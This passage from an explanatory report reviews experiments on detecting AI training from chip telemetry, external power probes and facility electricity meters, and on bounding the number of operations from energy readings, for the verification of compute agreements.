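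According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the optimizer update is the most distinctive part of that pattern. The update is memory-bound, so the tensor cores are nearly idle and power draw dips, for about 23 milliseconds per step in the earlier example of a 4-billion-parameter model. Inference has no such update, although its power draw also varies. Wang and colleagues found that power was high during prefill and lower during the longer decode stage. Power did not return to the chip's idle level during continuous serving, whereas in training runs it fell to near baseline whenever the run paused to save a copy of the model.

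Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is enough to tell training from other workloads, using 286 non-training set-ups on an H100. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range for training. Prefill and image recognition often overlapped with training because they can also be compute-bound, while decode stayed memory-bound. A verifier who knew only this ratio could tell decode from training, but often could not tell prefill from training.

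### Learning to recognise training

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the machine. They did not collect the tensor-core counter. Collecting these nine readings doesn't noticeably slow the chip or reveal the model's parameters or data. Rahman and Tajdari report that an earlier system called WAVE, which read more detailed counters through a developer tool, made programs 13 to 54 times slower.

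Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The training runs ranged from small image models to language models with 70 billion parameters. The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers, such as the average power draw, how much it varied, and how closely memory use at one moment matched memory use a few seconds later.

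A random forest then classified the windows. This method builds hundreds of decision trees from labelled examples and combines their results by vote. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. In the version designed for deployment, one forest classifies work as AI or non-AI, and another classifies AI work as training or inference. The second forest uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not the absolute levels of power and memory, which depend on the chip and the model.

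The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of windows from runs left out of its training data. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. To test it on new hardware, Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time and ran the classifier on that model. Accuracy was at least 99.4% each time, but this test is weaker than it looks because the classifier could have been trained on the same programs running on other chips. An early version of the classifier averaged 97.6% when they instead left out one kind of ordinary work at a time.

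A false-positive rate of 3.06% would be a problem in a real fleet. If 10,000 chips were only serving users, the classifier would flag about 300 of them in any half-minute window. Training made up 62% of the runs in the experiment, but if it made up 1% of the windows at a monitored data centre, only about a quarter of the flagged windows would be training. A verifier could raise the threshold or wait for several flags in a row, though waiting wouldn't help if the errors came from a few programs that the classifier always gets wrong. The paper also claims 100% accuracy on ordinary runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.06%, since all the inference and non-AI work was ordinary. Perhaps one figure is for whole runs and the other is for windows.

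The runs averaged less than three minutes each, so start-up made up a much larger share of them than it would of a training run lasting weeks. Some of the 166 numbers describe how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds, which a verifier who started watching in the middle of a run would miss. The experiment also left out serving many users at once, which is how large services normally run. This is probably its most important gap, because a verifier would mostly be looking at chips doing that.

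Gargiulo and Kulp placed a coil around the power cable of an H200 to pick up the magnetic field produced by the changing current. The coil does not respond to changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so it measures rapid fluctuations in the current but not its average level. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They made ten recordings of each model and task combination and each non-AI workload, which gave 930 recordings and about 78 minutes of data in total.

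They also used a two-stage random forest, this time with 30 numbers per recording. Most describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies, and the rest describe the rhythm of busy and quiet periods. The forest correctly classified 97% of recordings for language models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The very high sampling rate mattered little. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the data to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy was still 94.6%. They say the fast probe makes much shorter recordings possible, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reached 98.15% on 5-second windows with one reading per second. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole models, which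 is harder than holding out runs.

In their inference recordings, the chip only processed batches of input text, as in prefill, and did no decoding. Prefill is the kind of inference that most resembles training, but it is only part of what a serving chip does. Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a recording of a large training run might not. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that one training step of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds. About a fifth of 5-second recordings of that run would therefore have contained no update.

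The dip would also be harder to see. Each group of 128 chips shared one copy of the Llama model, so each chip had about 3.2 billion parameters to update. On an H200, the update would take about 18 milliseconds, or 0.3% of the step. It would take less if the developer also divided the update among the copies, as is common. Longer recordings would capture more updates, and the wait for other chips might be easier to see than the update itself, but neither experiment tested this at scale.

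### Checking for departures from declared work

A classifier has to recognise training on whatever chips and software the operator uses. Scher and Thiergart doubted that this would work between rival countries, because the verifier would have to fit the classifier to its own chips and then apply it to someone else's. A state could also have the resources to change how its chips behave in order to fool it. They suggest instead that an inspector with temporary access to the code confirm that certain chips are doing the declared work, such as serving one particular model, and record their power draw. After that, the inspector needs only the sensor, and asks to see the code again only if the readings differ from the recording. The operator could use harmless text during the inspection and confidential text afterwards, since the topic of a conversation should hardly affect the power draw.

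This makes training harder to hide, because it would have to look like the declared work, not just unlike training. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried the idea with a sensor outside the chip. In Kimpson's experiment, the declared work was decode, prefill and idling, and all the AI work used a small language model architecture with 168 million parameters.

The detector was an isolation forest, which learns only from examples of normal behaviour. It repeatedly divides the example windows at random values of randomly chosen measurements until each window is on its own. Unusual windows take fewer divisions to separate, so they get higher scores. Kimpson then set a threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work. The monitor scored a new 5-second window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were over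 the threshold.

On the test day, the chip ran 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, during periods of declared serving. Kimpson excluded four that the recordings cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median detection delay was 3 seconds, about as short as the three-window rule allows. An alarm was already on when 47 of the detected episodes began, and Kimpson counted these as detected only because the monitor had rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

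The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The test included only 28 minutes of declared serving, all of it decode. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but Kimpson estimates that the true false-alarm rate during serving could still be as high as six an hour. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about a thousand false alarms a minute.

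For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled recordings from the same chip. It also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms during the declared serving, while the declared-work check raised none. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the declared-work check if a classifier has already been trained on data from both the chip and the permitted work.

The declared-work check has a clearer advantage over a classifier fitted to recordings from elsewhere. Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings and then applied it to the new ones. When fitted only to ordinary work, it labelled 2.4% of the prefill windows as training, but when disguised training was added to the fitting data, it labelled all of them as training. These figures may be misleading, because the refitted classifier was less accurate than the original even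 on the original recordings (91% against 97%), and Kimpson's model was far smaller than any of theirs. Still, an inspector could not have known in advance which version to trust.

When an operator disguised training in ways the detector had not been fitted on, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43 to 100% of it, depending on the disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught 48 to 100%, or at least 98% with an added test for the optimizer's dip. Kimpson's declared-work check caught at least 99.9%, but Kimpson did not test the type of disguise on which the other two did worst, so these figures do not show that the check is more robust.

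An alarm from the declared-work check means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier flagged nothing. Training did not score higher than other undeclared work, so the score doesn't show whether undeclared work is training. The check also flagged every window of a run that went through the steps of training but discarded all the changes to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

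The choice between the two methods probably depends on what the operator has agreed to. A cloud provider whose customers can run anything they like can't treat every unfamiliar program as suspicious, so it needs a classifier. A treaty could instead require operators to declare everything they run on certain chips, which would make any undeclared work a reason to inspect. Keeping the recordings up to date would then be difficult. A real service runs many models, and the load on each chip changes with the number of users and the length of their conversations, so a legitimate surge in traffic might look like undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart leave open how finely to define a type of work, and every new type would require another inspection of the code.

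### Why the reference recordings must be complete and honest

The declared-work check uses some of its reference recordings to train the detector on what is normal and others to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either group is wrong.

If a declared activity is missing from both sets of recordings, the verifier will notice. When both sets contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. The failure was harder to notice when the detector learned only from decode but the threshold was set with recordings of both decode and idling. Idling got high scores because it was missing from the recordings the detector learned from. This raised the threshold from 0.57 to 0.79, above the scores for training, so the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier could easily have thought it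 was working.

A dishonest operator can cause the same silent failure by training a model while the inspector is recording. The detector then learns to accept training as part of the declared work. When training made up only 5% of the windows that set the threshold, the monitor missed one of the hidden training runs completely. When it made up 7% of the windows that the detector learned from, the monitor no longer flagged ordinary fine-tuning.

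A verifier can test for this by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the monitor whose threshold was too high because of idling flagged 0.17%. This test would not have caught the operator who trained during 5% of the threshold recordings, because that operator's monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly conducted training and missed only the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Kimpson concludes that inspectors should witness the recordings and use test cases that are as close to the declared work as the hidden work they are worried about.

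Inspectors also need to record the reference on several days. In one check, a reference made from windows spread over four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of the rest of its own run. The full reference, which drew on several sessions, flagged 0.6% of decode windows on the test day. The margin was still narrow, with declared work scoring between 0.39 and 0.68, undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71, and the threshold at 0.63.

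### What makes a reading trustworthy

Rahman and Tajdari's results, like those from Nvidia's own clusters, depend on genuine readings. A cloud provider can reasonably assume its readings are genuine, because its customers control only the software in the rented machine, but a verifier monitoring the owner of the chips can't. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log.

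Rahman and Tajdari set out what a distrustful verifier would need before it could rely on built-in telemetry:

- **Protected readings.** The monitor has to read the values from a source that the owner can't alter, such as a secure area within the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software). Otherwise the owner can simply return false values.
- **Signed transmission.** A key stored in the hardware has to sign the readings on their way to the verifier, so that the owner can't replace them with readings from a permitted job. Each signature should also include a fresh random number from the verifier, because the owner could otherwise resend genuine readings from an earlier day.
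- **Verified software.** The monitoring program has to prove through attestation that it is the agreed version. A modified classifier could label all work as inference and still send correctly signed reports.

Existing chips offer only part of this. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, a mode that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, provides attestation and some protection for telemetry. But according to Monfared and colleagues, Nvidia says the mode does not defend against advanced physical attacks, and other researchers have broken it at low cost. This is a serious weakness if a government owns the chips and keeps them in its own building.

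Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that doesn't require trusting either the chip or the host machine. The verifier sends the chip a calculation at a random time, checks the answer, and measures how long it took. A chip that is busy with something else will take longer. Different calculations test different parts of the chip, such as the tensor cores or the main memory. These tests use chip time and electricity. The researchers describe the measurements as rough indicators, not proof. A slow answer may show that a chip is busier than its owner claims, but not whether the competing work is training.

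An outside probe avoids forged telemetry because the verifier owns the sensor. But someone needs physical access to install a probe at every monitored chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The probe's output would also need protection from tampering.

There are practical obstacles too. The H200 in both experiments was a plug-in card with its own power cable, whereas the chips in large training clusters usually sit on shared boards, with no separate cable for each chip. Even on the card, the probe missed the current that arrives through the slot. Recording at Kimpson's rate also produces about 35 gigabytes per chip per day, so a large site would probably have to analyse the signal on the spot instead of storing it all.

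A verifier could perhaps use built-in readings everywhere and check some of them with outside meters. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's reported power draw with readings from a smart plug at the wall. Over 13 ordinary workloads, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every additional watt the chip reported. Individual readings typically differed by 38 watts from what this relationship predicts, so the comparison would reveal large misreporting of power but not small. It would not detect false readings of memory use or clock speed.

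### From one chip to a training run

Even a perfect training detector would not give the total number of operations, which the legal thresholds depend on. Neither the coil nor any of the nine built-in readings counts operations, and the coil can't even measure average current. Even when the hours of training are known, differences in utilisation leave the total uncertain by a factor of more than two. An energy meter can narrow this range somewhat, but the coil and the built-in readings don't do so by themselves.

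The physical meaning of "training" also differs from the legal one. Generating private synthetic data and writing answers during reinforcement learning are both inference on the chip, even where they legally count towards a model's training total. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, a perfect classifier would label 73% of the chips' time as inference. Scher and Thiergart think generating synthetic data could one day account for most of the cost of training. If so, a limit on training that relied on these detectors would miss most of the computation.

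None of the three experiments tried to identify which model a chip was running. Gargiulo and Kulp wanted a classifier that would work across models, and Kimpson used a single model design for all the AI work. Kimpson's check might therefore accept a different model of similar size in place of the declared one. This matters for Scher and Thiergart's proposal, in which a recording could be as specific as one model, in one number format, on a cluster of 128 H100s.

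The experiments also reveal little about behaviour across thousands of chips, since Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight together, all in one machine. They expect large runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to communicate so much, which seems plausible. But even correct labels for every chip would not show how large a training run was. If 1,000 customers each fine-tune a small model on eight H200s, the verifier sees 8,000 chips in training, just as it would if one company trained a single model on all 8,000. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the company would reach 10^25 operations in about five weeks, while each customer would need a century. To tell the two cases apart, the verifier has to know which chips are working together.

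## What an electricity meter reveals about the type and amount of work

A meter on a data centre's main power supply measures the combined power draw of all the chips behind it, so it can register whether thousands of chips are working in step, which a sensor on one chip can't. Two October 2026 papers by Kimpson, Baker and Graham examine what a verifier could learn from such a meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found that a verifier could use the meter to detect nearly every large training run that the operator doesn't disguise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that the meter on its own puts only a loose limit on how many operations the chips performed. Both papers assume that the verifier owns the meter, so neither result depends on trusting the operator's readings.

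### The rhythm of synchronised training

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate gradients at the same time and then exchange them. Power is high during the calculation and low during the exchange, and the cycle repeats at every training step. Because the chips are synchronized, their power swings add up, so 8,000 chips produce 8,000 times the swing of one chip. If the same chips ran 1,000 separate jobs on eight chips each, the jobs would not be synchronized and most of the swings would cancel. The combined swing of independent jobs grows only with the square root of the number of jobs, so the total would be about 250 times the swing of one chip, roughly a thirtieth of the swing from the single large run. A facility meter could therefore help distinguish one large run from many small ones.

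Power draw rises and falls strongly with each training step because chips wait for one another. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that each step changed the draw by only a few watts. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the average drop in large training runs at about 30%, but *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters cut their load by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second at the end of a step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 H100s going between full and idle power would change the draw by about 67 megawatts.

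The power drop is probably shallower when the developer overlaps communication with calculation more effectively. With perfect overlap, the chips would hardly wait, and the main drop left would be the brief one during the optimizer update. More efficient runs should therefore be harder to see on the meter.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

Standard methods easily find a steady rhythm by looking for one frequency that stands out over the whole recording. But the rhythm of a real run changes speed. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which such faults cut throughput by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours. Over five minutes, a drifting rhythm spreads across many frequencies and no longer stands out at any one.

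Their detector uses Viterbi tracking, a technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It processes five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each, starting 8 seconds apart.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It divides each result by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. This gives the contrast, which is high only at a frequency that stands out from the others in the same frame.
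4. It chooses one frequency in each frame so as to get the highest total contrast, after subtracting one point for every step to a neighbouring frequency between frames.

The score is this total divided by the number of frames. A one-point penalty has the same effect as a 2.7-fold drop in strength in a single frame. A real rhythm that slows gradually makes up for the penalty over the following frames, because it stays strong at its new frequency. Random fluctuations usually don't, because a frequency that is strong in one frame tends to be weak in the next.

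The detector reports training if the score is above a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues first simulated data centres without a large training run, which used 90% of their peak power for inference and the rest for four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. They set the threshold at the score that about 1% of these traces exceeded. They then replaced the inference with one large training run and counted how many of the new traces scored above the threshold.

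The tracker detected every run when the drift was 0.4 cycles per second or less, 99% of runs at 0.8, and 96% at 1.5, the largest drift tested. A standard fixed-frequency test detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% of runs with a drift of 0.1 and 23% with a drift of 0.4. The "at least 96%" in the paper's abstract is therefore the result for the largest drift, and most undisguised runs should be easier to detect.

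The false-alarm rate is less certain, because each result uses only 200 traces with training and 200 without, so a rate of 1% means that two traces without training exceeded the threshold. Even a true rate of 1% would be too high for continuous use, because a site that only served users would have about three false alarms a day across 288 five-minute windows. For longer monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues use a test that accumulates evidence across windows. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. By their formula, two consecutive windows scoring above all 5,000 reference windows would trigger an alarm, so an obvious training run could trigger one within about ten minutes.

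### Why the meter needs at least two readings a second

A meter has to take at least two readings per cycle to record a rhythm correctly. With one reading a second, a rhythm of 0.9 cycles per second looks exactly like one of 0.1, because each reading falls slightly earlier in the cycle than the one before. In the simulations, the tracker detected nearly all runs at two readings a second but only 33% at one.

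Two readings a second is enough only because the simulated meter does not filter out fast variations. At that rate, a meter can correctly record rhythms of up to one cycle per second, but half of the simulated range was faster. The faster rhythms appeared at false, lower frequencies (1.3 cycles per second looked like 0.7), and the tracker found them there. Some meters filter out fast variations to prevent such false readings. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency that the tracker searches.

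Averaging can also remove the signal. A reading averaged over a full second includes both the high and the low phase of a one-second cycle, so the two cancel out. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages, even at 20 readings a second, but was still 94% with half-second averages. An ordinary billing meter, which adds up energy over many minutes, would be useless for this purpose. Detection still requires far fewer readings than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe on an individual chip, which took 10 million a second.

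### Runs that the simulation may not represent

All of these results come from simulated power readings. The simulation uses Ko and Zhu's model of training, with drift added. No measurements from the newest data centres were public, so Ko and Zhu based their model on published studies of GPU power. They assumed 0.5 to 1.5 training steps per second because reports of disturbances on the electricity grid had linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second.

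Recordings from real facilities support the idea that the rhythm exists but suggest that it is often slower. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows load profiles from three kinds of training. In one, the load swings between 50 and 100% of its rated value once a second. The paper gives the general range as 0.05 to 1 cycles per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes steps of one to ten seconds. The tracker searches only above 0.3 cycles per second, so it could miss the main rhythm of any run with steps longer than about 3.3 seconds.

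Some of the largest runs could fall below the tracker's search range. Scher and Thiergart calculated a 6.2-second step for Llama 3.1 405B, which corresponds to 0.16 cycles per second. The tracker might still detect such a run, because a sudden dip in power once per step also produces weaker rhythms at multiples of the main frequency. By Krajacic and colleagues' formula, if power is high for 80% of each step, the rhythms at two and three times the main frequency are 81% and 54% as strong as the main one. For the Llama run, both would be inside the search range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test whether the tracker can detect a run this way. The verifier could also search lower frequencies, although this would require longer frames and make a drifting rhythm harder to follow.

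The simulated inference has even less support than the simulated training. Ko and Zhu do not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model and did not check it against recordings from a real service. They made inference noisy, with variations spread over a wide range of frequencies, so their false-alarm rate applies to real services only if those also lack a strong rhythm. The simulation also leaves out reinforcement learning, whose rhythm may disappear while the model is writing answers.

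Power smoothing could also weaken the signal at an honest operator's site. Large power swings can set off wider oscillations in the grid, which can disconnect equipment or cause blackouts. *EasyRider* describes smoothing hardware, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists other options, including software changes, smoothing in the GPUs and energy storage in the racks. The latter paper also mentions grid-connection requirements that limit oscillating demand. An operator could therefore remove most of the rhythm just by following its electricity supplier's rules.

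Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still swings. A meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. But if the storage is inside the racks, one meter per facility would no longer be enough, and the verifier would have to install meters much closer to the chips.

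### Other work with a rhythm

The tracker looks for a persistent rhythm in the power draw, and training is not the only work that has one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads and tested them with three classifiers, each of which combined several measures of rhythm or waveform. The loads were:

- a program that goes through all the steps of training but discards the result
- a calculation of gradients that never updates the model
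- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches back and forth
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

All three classifiers labelled at least 97% of the traces from every load as training. This was partly inevitable, because the first three loads were simulated training runs with few or no changes. The result still shows that no analysis of power readings can distinguish two programs that draw power in the same way.

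Some ordinary equipment and services could cause the same confusion. On a real A100, the chip's power management produced a rhythm within the tracker's range, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, whenever the load varied. This rhythm should matter less at a large site, because the controllers of separate chips are not synchronized. Machines that large services reserve for prefill are a more serious concern, because under constant load they may repeat the same calculations and transfers at regular intervals. Running a model over a large batch of text, as in a bulk evaluation, could produce a similar pattern.

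Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the rhythms their own instruments produce, and Kimpson and colleagues propose a similar list for each data centre. The verifier would need access to the site to compile the list, and would have to update it as equipment and services changed.

### From joules to operations

A digital circuit uses energy mainly when its wires and transistors change between 0 and 1. The power that a chip spends on this is

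power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where activity is the share of the circuit that changes in each clock cycle and capacitance is the amount of charge the circuit holds per volt. The number of operations per second is the number per cycle times the clock speed. Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels the clock speed and gives the energy per operation:

energy per operation = activity × capacitance per operation × voltage²

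Chips also use energy that doesn't depend on the number of operations, such as leakage current and cooling. Over a given period, the meter therefore reads

E = r × C + E₀

where E is the total energy, r the average energy per operation, C the number of executed operations and E₀ the overhead. The verifier wants to know C, which is (E − E₀) / r, but the meter gives only E.

Suppose an A100 draws 300 watts for an hour, or 1.08 million joules. If 80 of those watts are overhead and each operation takes 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip performed 7.9 × 10^17 operations, about 70% of its FP16 peak. If each operation takes 2 picojoules, it performed half as many. Both cases would produce the same reading, so a more accurate meter would not distinguish them.

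Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r varies by running large matrix multiplications on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory arrangement. They knew the exact number of operations and read the energy from the chip's own counter. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit integers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to change as many bits as possible.

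| Work on an A100 | Picojoules per operation | Operations per kilowatt-hour | Energy for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, cheapest data | 0.786 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 2.2 GWh |
| FP16, cheapest combination | 1.10 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.1 GWh |
| FP16, most expensive combination | 2.19 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 6.1 GWh |
| 32-bit numbers, most expensive data | 19.5 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 54 GWh |

One kilowatt-hour can therefore correspond to between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 operations, a factor of 25. Knowing that the chip used FP16 reduces this to a factor of two, which is slightly wider than the 30% margin that the European Commission allows for training totals. The range would be wider at a facility meter, because the reading includes cooling and other equipment. Servers account for between 60 and 90% of a data centre's electricity, according to Krajacic and colleagues.

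### Format, data and memory

Number format has by far the largest effect on energy per operation. With the data and memory arrangement held constant, the most energy-intensive format used 13.5 times as much as the least. A circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers has more parts that change state than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers. Some of the gap probably also comes from the type of circuit, since the A100 runs full 32-bit arithmetic on its general-purpose cores, at a sixteenth of the peak rate of FP16 on the tensor cores.

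The energy used varied by a factor of 1.88 depending on the values of the numbers. Multiplying zeros by zeros takes little energy because almost nothing in the circuit changes from one operation to the next. Random numbers and numbers resembling a model's intermediate results both took about as much energy as the pattern designed to change the most bits. Real AI work is therefore probably near the high end of the energy range in each format. A verifier who could rule out unusual data might get a better estimate than the full range suggests, but doing so would require information about the data that the meter doesn't provide.

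The researchers compared multiplications that reused one set of matrices, small enough in most formats to stay in the chip's built-in cache, with multiplications that kept fetching new matrices from main memory. The two differed by only 4%, even though an access to main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as an access to memory on the chip. In FP16, the test performed about 680 operations for every byte it moved, so the energy for each access was spread over many operations.

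Kimpson and colleagues expect memory to matter much more in memory-bound work, which they did not measure. In the earlier example of an H200 generating text for one user, the chip performs only 9.6 trillion operations a second. If it drew 400 watts, it would use about 42 picojoules per operation, more than twice the highest figure in the A100 test, even though the arithmetic is in an 8-bit format. Most of that energy would go to moving data and to overhead. Using the energy per operation from a compute-bound test could therefore greatly overestimate the number of operations a serving fleet performs.

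Voltage is the remaining factor. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The researchers could not control the clock on the machines they used, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 from typical chip voltages and left it out of the measured range. The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the factor of 25 between the tests with the lowest and highest energy per operation.

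### How much undeclared work a reading leaves open

A verifier may already know part of what the chips did, because the operator has declared it. The remaining uncertainty is how many additional operations could have taken place without pushing the reading above what the declared work could explain. Kimpson and colleagues derive an upper limit:

undeclared operations ≤ (range of r × declared operations + range of E₀) / lowest energy per undeclared operation

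The range of r matters because the verifier must accept any energy total up to the most that the declared work could have used. Time sets a second limit, since the additional operations must fit into the part of the period that the declared work leaves free. The paper's bound is the smaller of these two limits, divided by the number of operations the machine could perform in the period at the declared format's peak rate.

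For declared work in FP16, r ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The overhead of a single A100 ranges from about 60 to 101 watts, depending on what it did just before and allowing for a 5% error in the reading. The lowest measured energy for an additional operation is 0.51 picojoules, in 8-bit integers. Together these give a worst-case bound of 1.16 times the machine's FP16 capacity, reached when the declared work uses 42% of that capacity. The bound can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit integer operations at twice its FP16 rate. For one A100 over one hour, the uncertainty is about 1.3 × 10^18 operations.

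The figure of 1.16 is a measurement uncertainty, not an estimate of how much work operators hide. It may be too pessimistic, because it is calculated with every unknown at its least favourable value, a combination that perhaps no real machine could have. In separate tests, the same researchers found that the true worst case is at least 0.41. But 1.16 applies only if the verifier has already confirmed that the declared work ran and which number format it used. With only a meter, the uncertainty would be larger.

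Additional checks and assumptions reduce the bound, and each row of the table includes those above it.

| What the verifier adds | What this narrows | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the number format of the declared work | Energy per declared operation, to between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| Observation of clock speed and memory use | Effects of voltage and distance to memory | Not calculated |
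| Re-running the declared work on its own chips | Uncertainty in energy per declared operation, to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| An assumption that undeclared work resembles a measured part of a language model | Lowest energy per undeclared operation, from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| An assumption that the chip was active throughout | Range of overhead, from 41 to 31 watts | 0.059 |

No one can yet observe the clock speed in a way that a distrustful verifier could rely on. The verifier would need the chip to report it with a trustworthy signature, the site to lock it, or an antenna near the rack to pick it up. Without the clock speed, re-running the declared work hardly helps, because the verifier doesn't know what voltage the operator used. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound would then stay at about 1.

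Even when the clock speed is known, the bound of 0.34 depends on how similar the two sets of chips are. The assumed uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules is based on measurements of four A100s, which agreed to within 2 to 3%. For chips from different manufacturers, the researchers suppose the uncertainty could be 0.2 picojoules, which would raise the bound to about 0.54.

The largest proportional improvement in the bound, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the undeclared work is useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation is for multiplying zeros, which is useless. The researchers therefore measured a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in 8-bit form on real text, and found that an additional operation took 2.5 to 3.2 picojoules. Excluding useless work is reasonable, but two versions of one layer cannot establish a minimum for all useful work, and the researchers don't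 claim that they do. About 70% of the final bound of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead, and the bound would fall to 0.030 if the verifier could measure the overhead directly on site.

If the single-chip figures applied unchanged to 10,000 A100s over 30 days, a bound of 1.16 would leave an uncertainty of 9.4 × 10^24 operations, nearly as large as the EU's threshold of 10^25, while a bound of 0.059 would leave 4.8 × 10^23, about a twentieth of the threshold. However, Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a version of the bound for a whole facility. The declared work could be spread over the chips in many ways, each of which could leave a different uncertainty. An outside meter would also record the varying losses from cooling and power conversion.

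### Why both conclusions can be right

The two papers use different features of the same readings. The detector depends on when the power rises and falls, whereas an estimate of operations depends on total energy and ignores timing. Suppose two sites produce identical power readings, but one performs twice as many operations, using half the energy per operation. If both are training, the detector gives them the same score and is right about both. The estimate of operations is also the same for both sites, so if it is right for one, it is off by a factor of two for the other.

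The detector compares each frequency with the others in the same frame, so energy per operation does not affect it. Doubling the size of every swing would leave the score unchanged. A verifier who knew the exact number of operations still could not tell whether the chips were training, since inference can use just as many. Kimpson and colleagues note in their paper on detection that the meter measures only the product of operations per second and energy per operation.

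The difference in tone also comes from different standards. The 96% figure is an average for operators who hide nothing, while 1.16 is a worst case for operators who might hide as much as possible. A fairer comparison would use the results for disguised training. The researchers tried eight kinds of disguise, and the most effective one left 13% of runs undetected after a day. With that disguise, a small language model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. This is still better than the result for quantity, but detection is no longer close to certain, and how much more computation a large model would need is unknown.

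The evidence is stronger for the pessimistic conclusion, that one reading fits many totals. Kimpson and colleagues measured the range of energy per operation on real chips, and the conclusion would hold even if other chips had a somewhat different range. Their optimism about detection depends on simulated inference and on training steps that are fast enough for the tracker. The most useful next experiment would be to meter a real cluster that both trains and serves models, which they say they plan to do.

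Using both methods together might narrow the estimate of the quantity somewhat. A chip can't exceed its peak rate at any moment, and its power and clock speed can change only so fast, so the timing of the readings may rule out some explanations that are consistent with the total energy. Kimpson and colleagues expect combining the methods to help but have not calculated by how much.

How much a meter helps therefore depends on the rule being checked. At a site that has agreed to do only inference, a strong training rhythm is a reason to inspect, regardless of how many operations produced it. At a site that may train models below a certain size, a rhythm is expected, so the verifier needs to know which run it belongs to and how large that run is. To find that out, the verifier would have to rely on total energy, which only weakly constrains the number of operations.

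## Watching traffic between chips and re-running the work

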